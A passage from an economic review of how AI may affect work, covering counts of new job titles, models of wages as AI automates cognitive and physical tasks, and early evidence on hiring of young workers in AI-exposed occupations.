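The Census Bureau does not publish how many people hold each job title, so the researchers assumed that workers are spread evenly across the titles in their occupation. If an occupation has 200 titles and 10 are new, 5 percent of its workers count as doing new work. On this assumption, about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 held a title that the bureau had added since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent in production jobs.

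The same four economists later counted workers in new job titles directly. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), they matched workers' own job descriptions, from confidential census records, to the titles in the index. They found that 18.3 percent of workers in 2011–2023 held job titles added since 1970. The older method gives a share of about one in three for the same titles.

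If the 60 percent figure is too high by the same proportion, the true share is about a third, which is still a great deal of work. The share could well be higher, because older job titles have had longer to attract workers and the direct count used a strict test for calling a job new.

### What a new title proves

The Census Bureau adds a job title once enough people describe their work that way, but the work may be much older. The bureau added "sommelier" only in 2010. The 1910 census listed one of the Wright brothers as "Inventor, aeroplane", forty years before the bureau added a title for airplane designers.

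A new title also doesn't prove that there is an extra job. Some people who now call themselves solar electricians would otherwise be ordinary electricians. But an accountant who took up "what if" analysis kept the old title, so counting new titles misses new tasks inside existing jobs.

The bureau also rarely deletes titles, so the index can't show how much old work disappeared or how long new work lasted. Autor and colleagues found that mentions of a new title in digitised books typically fall by 20 to 50 percent in the three to five decades after it enters the index. These counts measure language rather than employment, but they suggest that new jobs used to fade over decades rather than years.

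Figures for single decades are even less reliable. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) reports that job titles added in the 1980s made up 3.8 percent of work in 1990, while those added in the 1990s made up 11.4 percent in 2000. The bureau barely updated its index for 1990 and caught up in 2000, so the increase may not reflect a boom in new work. An earlier study by the economist Jeffrey Lin, which used other catalogues of titles, shows a fall from 8.2 percent to 4.4 percent between the same two years.

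New work also tends to go to people other than those whom machines displace, so a 49-year-old bookkeeper who loses her job gains little from new jobs for cybersecurity analysts. In the direct count, workers under 30 were the most likely to hold a new job title and those aged 55 to 64 the least likely. People with advanced degrees were more likely to hold one than high school graduates in the same occupation, industry and county.

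### Which inventions create work

Autor and colleagues used patents to test where new job titles come from. They compared the text of American patents from 1920 to 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation: the tasks its workers do, and its job titles, which stand for what the occupation produces. A patent that resembles the tasks counts as automation. For example, a 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine matches the work of mail handlers. A patent that resembles the titles counts as augmentation, meaning it improves or extends what the occupation offers. For example, a 1999 patent for a method of strengthening fingernails matches the title of fingernail technician. Some patents count as both.

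Occupations with 10 percent more exposure to augmentation gained new job titles about 2 percent faster over a decade. Exposure to automation made no clear difference after the researchers controlled for augmentation. To better isolate cause and effect, they looked at patents that followed breakthroughs two decades earlier. By that estimate, 10 percent more augmentation raised an occupation's employment by about 0.36 percent over a decade, and 10 percent more automation lowered it by about 0.42 percent.

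In these data, the patents that replaced tasks were generally not the ones that led to new job titles, even though the same occupations often received both kinds. This doesn't support the common assumption that technology creates jobs as a result of destroying others. Demand also mattered, as Chinese import competition slowed the arrival of new titles in the occupations it hit, and changes in the age of the population created new ones in personal services.

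An occupation can also stop producing new work. Between 1940 and 1980, both employment and the number of job titles grew quickly for bookkeepers, typists and secretaries. After 1980, few new titles appeared for typists, secretaries and bank tellers, and their employment fell relative to other occupations. New work moved to the professions and, to a lesser extent, to low-paid services. That pattern may not continue with AI, since del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find broad agreement across measures of AI exposure that better-paid jobs are the most exposed.

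### Displacement and reinstatement since 1947

In their 2019 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the yearly change in American labour demand from new tasks, which add to it (reinstatement), and from automation, which reduces it (displacement).

| Period | Displacement | Reinstatement | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1987 | −0.48% | +0.47% | −0.01% |
| 1987–2017 | −0.70% | +0.35% | −0.35% |

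For forty years, new tasks replaced almost exactly the demand for labour that automation removed. Over the next thirty years, they fell short by a total of about 10 percent of labour demand. Rising productivity still increased total demand for labour, but more slowly than before.

Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred displacement and reinstatement from changes in each industry's labour share, after removing the part that changes in wages and the cost of capital could explain. They counted any remaining fall over a five-year window as displacement and any remaining rise as reinstatement. If automation cut an industry's labour share by 3 points while new tasks added 2, the method would record 1 point of displacement and no reinstatement. It therefore probably understates both effects, and some of the apparent change after 1987 could come from a change in the mix of industries with net falls and net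 rises.

The method would also count as automation any fall in the labour share that came from firms' power to charge higher prices.

The patent evidence has different weaknesses but supports the same conclusion. Between 1940–1980 and 1980–2018, the employment gain from 10 percent more augmentation fell from about 0.5 to 0.3 percent a decade. The loss from 10 percent more automation rose from about 0.3 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, to 0.5 percent. Autor and colleagues think their measures are too new to settle the matter, but the balance probably shifted against workers well before modern AI.

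### How long does a new task stay human?

Economic models usually assume the condition that makes new tasks good for workers. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), for example, defines a new task as one at which even a novice is more productive than a machine. Such a model can show how new human tasks would affect workers, but not that AI will leave any for them to do.

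How much work new tasks provide for people also depends on how long people keep their advantage in them. Suppose new tasks equal to 1 percent of all work appear each year. If people keep doing each task for 40 years, then after 40 years they will be doing 40 years' worth of new tasks, or 40 percent of all work. If they keep each task for only 5 years, the share never exceeds 5 percent.

| Years each new task stays human | Share of all work, at 1% new tasks a year | New tasks needed each year to reach 40% |
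|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40% | 1% |
| 20 | 20% | 2% |
| 10 | 10% | 4% |
| 5 | 5% | 8% |
| 1 | 1% | 40% |

The rate of 1 percent a year may be too high. Direct counts of new job titles give a rate of a little under 0.4 percent of work a year, both for 1930–1950 and for the five decades after 1970. However, these counts miss new tasks within existing titles and new work that has since disappeared.

A drop from 40 years to 5 could be hard to notice at first. If AI took over only tasks created from now on, the 40 percent would stay the same for five years and then shrink by one point a year. But if AI could also do the older tasks, those more than five years old, which make up 35 percent of all work, would be at risk immediately.

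Short-lived tasks are also bad for the people who learn them. Two years of training is hard to justify for a task that lasts 5 years rather than 40. If every task lasted 5 years, someone with a 40-year career would have to retrain about eight times.

General-purpose AI will probably shorten the time between a new task appearing and its automation. In the past, somebody had to notice the task, design a machine for it and sell enough machines to pay for the design. Telephone operating was a new job in the late 1870s, and AT&T took a century to finish automating it. General-purpose AI removes much of the design step. If a firm invents a new kind of market report, it can ask the AI system it already uses to write one the same day.

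AI may do a new task badly at first, especially if it has no examples to learn from or if success depends on knowledge that nobody has written down, but people start as beginners too. A new task also has few of the ties to other activities that slowed automation at AT&T, so firms might hand new tasks to AI faster than old ones.

Pay could suffer even where people keep a new task for a while. In 2011–2023, workers whose job titles dated from 2000–2018 earned about 5 percent more than similar workers whose titles already existed in 1970. The premium was under 2 percent for titles from the 1980s and 1990s, and there was none for titles from the 1970s. Autor and colleagues think the premium fades as more people acquire the expertise the new work requires, though they can't rule out that the newest titles simply belong to better jobs. If AI learned the same skills within months, the expertise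 might stop being scarce before many people had finished training.

### Where new human work could come from

In their 2025 review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues said they knew of no academic work that systematically predicts new occupations. The lack of predictions isn't evidence that no new occupations will appear, since hardly anyone in 1940 could have foreseen the wind turbine technician. But the job titles that have appeared since 1940 are only weak evidence that more will follow, because nearly all of them arrived when machines could do few cognitive tasks.

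Supervising AI is the most obvious candidate for a new task that could absorb workers. The amount of output to check grows with AI use, but the hours people spend checking need not. If checking a report takes a tenth as long as writing it, people have to check ten times as many reports as they used to write to stay as busy. Checking is also a cognitive task, and one AI system can review the work of another. People would keep this work longest where the reviewing system is likely to miss the same errors as the first one, or where the check is meant to keep a human in control.

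Legal responsibility is harder for AI to take over. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models a firm that gives each task to a person or an AI system, whichever costs less once risk is included. For AI, the risks are unreliable work, broken rules and damage to the firm's reputation. Suppose it costs $50 to have a person approve a loan and $1 to have AI do it. The person keeps the task only while the expected cost of AI's risks is more than $49 higher than that of the person's. Better AI reduces the risk from mistakes.

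A law that requires a human decision, as in American radiology, doesn't weaken in this way. If every AI decision needed separate human approval, the work of approving them would grow with AI use, but firms would have a strong reason to let one person approve thousands of decisions.

Some customers want a person to do the work. *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists consumer preferences among the factors that determine how far AI replaces labour. For example, people still pay to watch human chess champions, even though computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s. AI can't take over this kind of work by getting better at it, because the human is part of what the customer is buying.

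But people have to keep preferring a human even when the alternative is cheaper and more convenient. Bank customers could always talk to a teller, and most stopped coming. This kind of work grows only with the number of people who want it and can afford it, not with AI use itself. It also may not pay especially well. New job titles with no link to technology, a much broader group that includes drama therapists and conference planners, pay only about 1 percent more than similar older jobs, compared with nearly 4 percent more for titles linked to technology.

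The most hopeful possibility is that AI will invent new products, which is how augmentation created work in the past. Such invention would grow with AI use and could raise the number of new tasks that appear each year. But if people kept each new task for 5 years instead of 40, that number would have to rise eightfold to compensate, counting only tasks that people do better or more cheaply than machines. Solar panels created work for electricians because someone had to install them on roofs, but an online service that AI designs, sells and runs might create almost none. Until robots improve, new human work is therefore more likely to come from building, installing and repairing what AI invents than from the professions, where much new work has appeared since 1980.

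## What would wages depend on if AI could do nearly all cognitive work?

If AI did nearly all cognitive work but not physical work, wages would depend on how essential the remaining work was, how many people moved into it and how soon robots could do it too. If machines could do everything, people could still earn something, but no more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

### When physical work remains

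Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, model the first case. They divide the economy into intelligence tasks, which people can do remotely, and physical tasks, which people must do in person. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, although they take a lot of thought. In their model, AI gradually takes over the intelligence tasks, and displaced workers move into physical ones. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) also predicts that cognitive workers will look for manual jobs once AI lowers their wages far enough relative to manual wages.

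Plentiful intelligence pushes wages up by making physical work more productive, for example when better diagnosis makes a nurse's hour more useful. But office workers who move into physical work push wages down, because they compete for the same jobs and have to share the same vans, kitchens and hospital wards. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline, wages rise at first and fall later.

Kording and Marinescu estimate that about 30 percent of American workers do physical work, counting those who have to use their feet or legs on the job. If everyone else moved into physical work, the number of physical workers would rise 3.4-fold. In the baseline version of their wage formula, total output would also have to rise 3.4-fold to keep wages level.

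Physical work is less essential if customers readily accept an app in place of a visit, and wages then fall more steeply once AI does most intelligence tasks. Wages also depend on how fast AI capacity grows. When it doubles every six months in the model, wages rise throughout the automation of intelligence tasks and then level off, because physical work limits how much further intelligence can contribute.

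None of this protects wages once robots can do the physical work. Kording and Marinescu expect robots to spread slowly because of their price. The price of having AI do a given task halves roughly every six months, while the price of the average industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 to about $20,000 over thirty years, or about 5 percent a year. But these prices may be a poor guide to how fast robots will spread. Robots are rare in kitchens and hospital wards largely because they cope badly with unfamiliar surroundings, and better AI could help with that even if hardware prices didn't fall. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, assumes that AI-run robots will be able to do any physical work soon after AI can do all cognitive work.

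Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, finds that workers can keep a stable share of income as long as some essential physical task needs people, and lose it when none does. He gives an example in which AI can do all cognitive work after 11.5 years and all physical work after 92. These dates mean little because he uses an estimate of the world's computing capacity per second as the capacity for a whole year, and sets it against a workforce of only half a million people. He also assumes that computing capacity grows by 22 percent a year. If it doubled every year, the 92 years would shrink to 27. For comparison, Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, cites an estimate that American spending on computing for AI grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025.

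### A wage that rises and then falls

The earlier example of essential tasks, with σ at 0.5, gave the economy unlimited free machines. Suppose instead that all the machines together can do K times as much work as the whole workforce. They can do a fraction β of the tasks, each as well as a person, and people share the rest. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, derive formulas for this case:

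output per worker = 1 / ((1 − β)² + β²/K)

wage = (1 − β)² × (output per worker)²

Output per worker and the wage are both 1 before any automation. The formulas stop applying once β reaches K/(1 + K). Beyond that point, too little work is left that only people can do, so some people do the same tasks as machines, and an hour of human or machine work earns 1.

| Tasks that machines can do (β) | Wage if K = 2 | Wage if K = 10 | Wage if K = 100 |
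|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 70% | 1.0 | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 1.2 | 30.5 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Suppose the first 70 percent of tasks are cognitive and the rest physical. With K at 10, the wage rises almost fivefold while AI takes over the cognitive tasks, then falls as robots take over the physical ones. Output grows throughout, reaching 11 times its original level, but at the end the owners of the machines receive ten elevenths of it.

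If the amount of machinery, K, is 2, the wage has returned to 1 before robots have taken over any tasks, because there are too few machines to raise output much and too many people compete for the remaining tasks. If K is 100, the wage is still rising when machines can do 90 percent of tasks. The same amount of automation can therefore be very good or very bad for workers, depending on how much machinery there is.

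### A race between automation and investment

Owners build more machinery when it earns a high return. Korinek and Suh simulate the race between this investment and automation. In their business-as-usual scenario, the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1 percent a year, and output and wages both grow by roughly 2 percent a year indefinitely.

Two other scenarios end in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do every task people can. If that takes 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In the last scenario, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but a long tail of difficult ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

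Korinek and Suh's starting values determine how far wages fall. They imply a drop of 64 percent, from 1.40 at the beginning to 0.50 after full automation. Output then grows by 18 percent a year while wages stay constant.

If some tasks always remain for people, wages in this model keep rising as long as the share of human tasks shrinks more slowly than capital can grow in the long run. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, capital can grow by 18 percent a year. By comparison, Kording and Marinescu cite official figures in which American capital input grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1987 to 2024. High returns would speed up investment, but if power plants and factories take longer to build than the model allows, wages would fall at a slower pace of automation than the calibration implies.

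Korinek and Suh also try several changes to the model. If AI speeds up research, everything becomes more productive, including labour, and wages can recover even after full automation. If 10 percent of income goes to an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as judge or priest, and enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing. Deliberately slowing automation would also keep wages growing, but the economy would eventually lose almost all of the output it could have had.

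### When machines can do everything

Korinek compares AGI with two earlier eras. Before industrialisation, land was scarce and people were plentiful, so wages stayed near subsistence. Afterwards, labour was the scarce input, and output in rich countries grew about 20-fold. If machines could do everything, labour would no longer be scarce.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what wages would then depend on. It assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work with enough compute, meaning computing capacity plus the energy and equipment needed for physical work, and that compute grows without limit.

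Restrepo divides work into "bottleneck" and "supplementary" work. The economy can't keep growing unless it gets more bottleneck work or pays ever higher prices for it. Producing energy, feeding people and moving goods are likely examples. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. His examples include hospitality, crafts, customer support and academic economics.

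In the long run, AI does every bottleneck task, though people may still share some of that work. If a bottleneck task were left to people alone, its supply would stay fixed while everything else grew, and its price would rise until it was worth using compute to do the task. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

A worker's contribution to bottleneck work is then worth exactly the compute it saves. Suppose AI needs 2 units of compute to do what one worker does. An economy with 1,000 units of compute and 100 workers produces as much as one with 1,200 units and no workers. Leaving out supplementary work, output is

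Y = A × (Q + c × L)

where Q is the amount of compute, L is the number of workers, c is the compute it takes to replace one worker, and A is the output from one unit of compute. The wage is A × c. Before AGI, more compute could make each worker more valuable, because the economy needed both. Now the two simply add up, so doubling the amount of compute leaves the wage where it was.

The labour share of income tends to zero because wages stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows. In the example, workers supply 200 units and compute supplies 1,000, so workers receive 17 percent of income. Their share falls to 2 percent if compute grows to 10,000 units, and to 0.2 percent if it grows to 100,000.

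Restrepo's own figures suggest that this could take a while. He estimates that a human brain can perform 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that all the economy's computers together can perform about 10²¹, which equals only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. This comparison is very rough, since AI may need far more or far less computation than a brain to do the same work. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) makes the change look much closer by giving 10¹⁸ as the capacity of all human brains combined.

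Lichtenberg's headline also presents a possibility as a prediction. Restrepo writes that much of today's work "may never be automated" because compute has better uses. But supplementary jobs would survive for this reason only while they paid less than it would cost to automate them.

### The ceiling as an hourly wage

The most a worker can earn in an hour is the amount of compute needed to reproduce that hour's work, multiplied by the price of compute. The numbers in the table are hypothetical. A chip-hour is one AI chip running for one hour.

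| Hypothetical case | Chip-hours to replace one hour of work | Price of a chip-hour | Highest possible hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | $2.00 | $40.00 |
| Better algorithms | 5 | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Better algorithms, chips scarce | 5 | $6.00 | $30.00 |
| Better algorithms, chips plentiful | 5 | $0.50 | $2.50 |

At the starting point, an employer who had to pay a worker more than $40 an hour would rent chips instead. The wage wouldn't fall to zero, because hiring the worker frees the 20 chips for other work worth $40 an hour. If the cost of the AI halved every six months, the rate Kording and Marinescu report, the wage ceiling would fall from $40 to $2.50 in two years.

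A lower ceiling on a worker's dollar wage hurts him when AI improves faster at his own tasks than at making what he buys. If better algorithms instead cut the cost of everything to a quarter, what he buys gets cheaper too, so the lower ceiling need not be a loss. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) has a similar result, in which workers whom AI can replace completely earn only the price of AI's work, while workers whose skills complement AI gain.

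People can partly protect their wages by moving to the work that would take AI the most compute. If filling in charts would take AI 1 chip-hour and calming frightened patients would take 30, the most a nurse could be paid is much higher for calming patients.

In Restrepo's model, wages can fall to the ceiling gradually or suddenly. If a shortage of compute is holding back automation, wages adjust smoothly as computing capacity grows. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, workers' pay drops to the ceiling as soon as AI can do the last of their tasks that only humans could do, because they lose the premium they earned for it.

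The ceiling doesn't apply where customers insist on a person, as they do in chess. In *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) give athletes as another example. Restrepo replies that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch, and asks whether parents would refuse better medical care for a sick child because a machine provides it. His argument is persuasive for medicine, where people mainly want to get well, but much less so for sport.

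### Does comparative advantage guarantee good jobs?

A common reply to fears about AGI is that comparative advantage will always leave work for people. A producer has a comparative advantage in making something if it gives up less of other things to make it than another producer would, even if the other producer is better at making everything.

Suppose AI can write 10 reports or hold 5 consultations in a chip-hour, while a person can write 1 report or hold 2 consultations in an hour. AI gives up two reports for every consultation and the person gives up only half a report, so the person should hold consultations. If AI does some of both, a consultation sells for as much as two reports. The person then earns the value of four reports an hour by holding consultations, compared with one by writing.

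Suppose AI then becomes ten times better at consultations, so that a chip-hour yields 50 of them but still only 10 reports. A consultation is now worth a fifth of a report. The person switches to writing and earns one report an hour, a quarter of the previous pay. Trade still helps, because one report buys five consultations and the person could have held only two in the same hour.

Comparative advantage guarantees that people who trade do at least as well as they would by consuming only what they make themselves, but their wages may still be too low to pay for the food and housing they need to live. Horses could still pull a plough after the tractor arrived, but most horses' work was worth less than the cost of their feed.

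It also doesn't guarantee that any work will be done only by people. Restrepo points out that when one trading partner is much larger than the other, the large one can produce both goods and set their relative price. An AI economy with abundant compute would be the large partner, so it would determine the price at which people sell their work.

### Would average wages be higher than today?

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn more with AGI than before it. If a small fraction of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced exactly as they did before it existed, their output would be worth as much as they used to earn. In a competitive economy, no such move can raise total output, so their contribution to the AGI economy, and therefore their wages there, must have been worth at least as much.

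The argument is valid given its assumptions, but it proves less than the claim suggests because Restrepo's proof starts from an economy with no compute, in which machines can do none of the work. Today's economy is already partly automated. In the earlier table, the wage is the same at 0 percent and 100 percent automation, which is consistent with his result. But with K at 10, the wage falls by nearly four fifths between 70 percent and 100 percent automation. Thompson and colleagues also doubt that moving from today's partial automation to full automation would benefit workers.

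Restrepo's proof also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. But people in the zone and data centres would both need land and energy. Suppose a worker there produces goods worth $60,000 a year, using land and energy that cost $10,000, and keeps $50,000. If demand from the AGI economy raises the price of land and energy fivefold, the worker keeps only $10,000. The economist Seth Benzell makes the same objection in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast with Andrey Fradkin. He still sees a 70 percent chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI.

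Restrepo accepts that the logic fails if other inputs are scarce, but he replies that AGI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land, and that even if it didn't, the total of wages and land rents would still rise. The first reply is more convincing for energy than for land near cities, where people want to live. The second is little help to tenants, who pay the higher rents instead of receiving them. Average wages could well rise, but only if AI relieves these shortages faster than it adds to them, and Restrepo's model doesn't show that it would.

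Thompson and colleagues raise two further objections to Restrepo's model. It rules out changes in how people spend their money as they get richer, for example on more health care and entertainment. Such changes could help workers if people prefer human carers and performers. Restrepo also assumes that competition makes employers pay workers what their work is worth. If the owners of AI companies gained overwhelming political power, workers might not receive even that.

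### Does the cost of automating each task slow this down?

Thompson and colleagues also think the transition could be slow, because a task that AI can do may still be too expensive to automate. They cite a 2024 study of computer vision, software that interprets images, in which people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

*AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies one reason for this. A firm may have to pay a fixed cost to adapt AI to a task before it saves anything. Suppose adapting the software costs $600,000 and then saves $6,000 a year for each worker who does the task. Over five years, a firm needs at least 20 such workers to break even. So a large company will automate the task while a small one won't, even though the software works equally well for both.

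Lashkari and colleagues estimate these costs for computer vision and project that by 2035 the technology will reach 23 percent of American firms, which together employ 60 percent of workers. Differences in scale account for about 63 percent of the variation between tasks in how well AI competes with people. In their projections, the labour share falls and later recovers. In the March 2026 draft of *AI and Scale*, real wages rise throughout and output is about 7 percent higher by 2075, but these results cover only one narrow kind of AI.

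General-purpose AI removes much of this brake. *The last mile problem in AI* separates the cost of training a general model from the cost of customising it for a particular use. The developer pays the training cost once and spreads it over all its customers. Customising used to require collecting examples and retraining the model, but now a firm can often just describe the task in words. If that lowers the fixed cost in the example from $600,000 to $6,000, the software pays for itself within a year in an office with one worker.

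Firms still have to connect the AI to their records, test it on their own cases and reorganise the work around it, which slows automation. Kording and Marinescu cite a 2025 report in which 40 percent of firms had started using general-purpose language models, but only 5 percent had succeeded with custom-built AI tools. AI can increasingly do this integration work itself, since most of it is cognitive. The delay should last longer for physical work, where each site may need its own cameras, robots and safety checks. But the delay doesn't reliably protect workers in small firms, because a large competitor that automates can undercut their employer.

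### Which mechanisms would still work?

The table shows how the mechanisms behind the reassurance stories and those in the AGI models work at three levels of automation. "Narrow automation" means machines that each do a few tasks, like the ATM or the tractor.

| Mechanism | What it needs | Narrow automation | AI does most cognitive tasks | Machines can do all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower prices raise demand for the same product | Price-sensitive customers, and enough human work left in each unit | Sometimes, as in early factory weaving | Mainly for products with a lot of physical work in them | No, firms can meet the extra demand with machines |
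| Savings create jobs in other industries | Other work that machines can't do, and customers with money | Yes, as when farming shrank | Yes, but mostly in physical and in-person work | Only where customers want a person |
| Remaining tasks become more valuable | Essential tasks that only a limited number of people can do | Often | At first, until too many workers arrive or robots follow | No |
| New tasks appear | People who do them better or more cheaply than machines for years | Yes, though less since the 1980s | Mostly in building, installing and repairing | Only at or below the compute ceiling, unless customers want a person |
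| Investment raises wages | Capital that grows faster than human tasks disappear | Yes | Possibly, if automation is slow enough | No, new machines can replace any worker |
| Comparative advantage | Scarce compute, and affordable land and energy | Yes | Yes, at uncertain pay | Some paid work, but not necessarily a living wage |
| Fixed cost of automating each task | Expensive adaptation to every use | Yes, especially in small firms | Weakly in offices, more in physical work | Only as a delay |
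| Law or customers require a person | Rules and preferences that last | In a few jobs | In some jobs, such as radiology | Yes, as long as the rules and preferences last |

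## Which of these mechanisms can be seen in the labour market so far?

The clearest change in the United States is that fewer young people are getting jobs in occupations exposed to AI. Total employment in those occupations is still growing, though a little more slowly than elsewhere, and pay has hardly changed. AI probably caused part of the drop in young people's hiring, but nobody has established how much.

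### What each mechanism predicts

| If this effect dominates | Jobs in exposed occupations | Pay | Price of the output | Amount sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over tasks and customers buy little more | Fall | Falls or stops growing | Falls if the savings are large | Hardly rises |
| Customers buy much more at the lower price | Hold steady or rise | Holds steady or rises | Falls | Rises a lot |
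| The remaining human tasks become more valuable | Rise or fall, depending on demand | Rises for people who can do those tasks | Falls | Rises |
| New tasks appear | Rise, often under new titles | Rises at first | No clear prediction | New products appear |

Employment data alone can't separate these effects, especially while firms are slow to dismiss workers. Data on prices and sales would help most, but the main studies of AI measure only employment, hours and pay. They are therefore much better at detecting displacement than at testing whether cheaper output is raising demand, the mechanism behind the teller story.

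### Young workers on American payrolls

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its data to follow a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, and sorted occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent overall and by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth.

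Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment rose by about 10 percent in the three fifths of jobs least exposed to AI and fell by about 11 percent in the other two fifths. Their employment in the more exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

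Even if AI caused this whole gap, it would have removed only about 1.2 percent of the sample's jobs. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the exposed occupations.

Firms reduced their young staff by hiring fewer people. Departures also fell, at least as much in exposed occupations as in others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a Californian study that found tentative signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates, so layoffs may have contributed too.

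The researchers then used data on what people ask Anthropic's AI model Claude to do. Among the youngest workers, employment fell by about 10 percent more for each standard deviation increase in use that replaced human work. There was no such pattern for use that assisted people, which was associated with slightly faster job growth among workers in their forties. These results are consistent with AI displacing beginners and complementing experienced staff.

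In the patent record and among telephone operators, automation hurt older workers most. One explanation for why AI has so far hurt younger workers more is that it is better at what people learn from textbooks than at what they learn on the job. The difference may also reflect AI adoption being at an early stage, since a firm can stop hiring long before it is ready to dismiss anyone.

Base pay changed little for workers of any age or level of exposure to AI, although the data exclude bonuses and shares. In the basic task model, displaced workers accept lower pay and stay employed. The firms in the data instead hired fewer people at roughly the same pay, so steady wages are weak evidence that AI has not displaced workers.

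### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Several other changes could have reduced the hiring of young people in the same occupations:

- Interest rates. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022. Allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the gap unchanged, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked. But the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect on office work.
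- Earlier over-hiring. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference. Exposed occupations in general did boom in the pandemic. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall undid the boom and were over by late 2022, which leaves 17 to explain.
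- Remote work and offshoring. Firms that manage staff at a distance may prefer experienced people, or hire abroad. Lambert and Schindler, whose study Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss, find that remote work accounts for much of the apparent AI effect in data from online professional profiles and job advertisements. It does not in the payroll data. The gap also appears in jobs that people can't do from home, but these include bank tellers, whose numbers were falling long before ChatGPT.
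- A general hiring slump. About a quarter of workers aged 22 to 25 turn 26 each year, so the group shrinks quickly when firms hire less for any reason. Exposed occupations may be hit harder because more of their recruits start after college. However, the gap also appears in jobs that don't need a degree.
- Education. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 points to 9. In a second sample it falls from 19 to 6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

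Education is the most serious of these because it is the only one that greatly reduces the estimate when controlled for. Disrupted schooling in the pandemic may have left graduates less prepared for work. But if AI is best at replacing what colleges teach, controlling for education also removes part of AI's effect.

The gap between the most and least exposed fifths also depends on the data used. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of more than 20 points in both. They differ for education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey's answers. ADP's sample also overrepresents large firms, so some young people may have found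 similar jobs at small ones.

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) extends the comparison to September 2026 using the monthly household survey. For the latest period, it estimates a gap of about 4.5 percent with a standard error of nearly 8, which is too imprecise to rule out either no gap or one almost as large as in the payroll data.

### Why the Danish results look different

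For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024, in 11 highly exposed occupations such as accounting, customer support and software development. They linked the answers to official records and compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT appeared. They found no average effect on earnings or hours and could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent.

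The period studied explains more of this than differences between Denmark and the United States do, since young Danes also lost ground in exposed occupations. The Danish records stop in December 2024, when chatbots were much weaker and the American gap was smaller. But well over half of today's American gap had already opened by then.

The two studies differ mainly in what they compare. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare exposed occupations with less exposed ones, while Humlum and Vestergaard compare workers and workplaces within exposed occupations. Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not cut young staff faster than other workplaces did.

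That could mean that something other than AI reduced the hiring of young people, or that AI affected both kinds of workplace. An accounting firm that doesn't use AI can still lose business to one that does, or put off recruiting because it expects to need fewer people.

The contrast between workplaces was also fairly weak. About 7 percent of workers used chatbots daily where employers gave no support, compared with 28 percent where employers offered encouragement, tools and training. If only daily use affected staffing, a 2 percent limit on the effect for a whole workplace would still allow the labour needed for each additional daily user's work to fall by nearly 10 percent (0.02/0.21). The Danish study is good evidence against large early effects on chatbot users, but weaker evidence about hiring across an occupation.

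It also gives rare evidence on complementary and new tasks. About 85 percent of users put the time they saved into other tasks. Where employers had active AI programmes, 17 percent of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output, compared with 8 percent elsewhere. So far this has changed what people do at work without creating additional jobs.

The earnings of chatbot users who moved to a new occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' did. But people often change jobs to get a raise, so chatbots may not have caused the difference.

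### Translators

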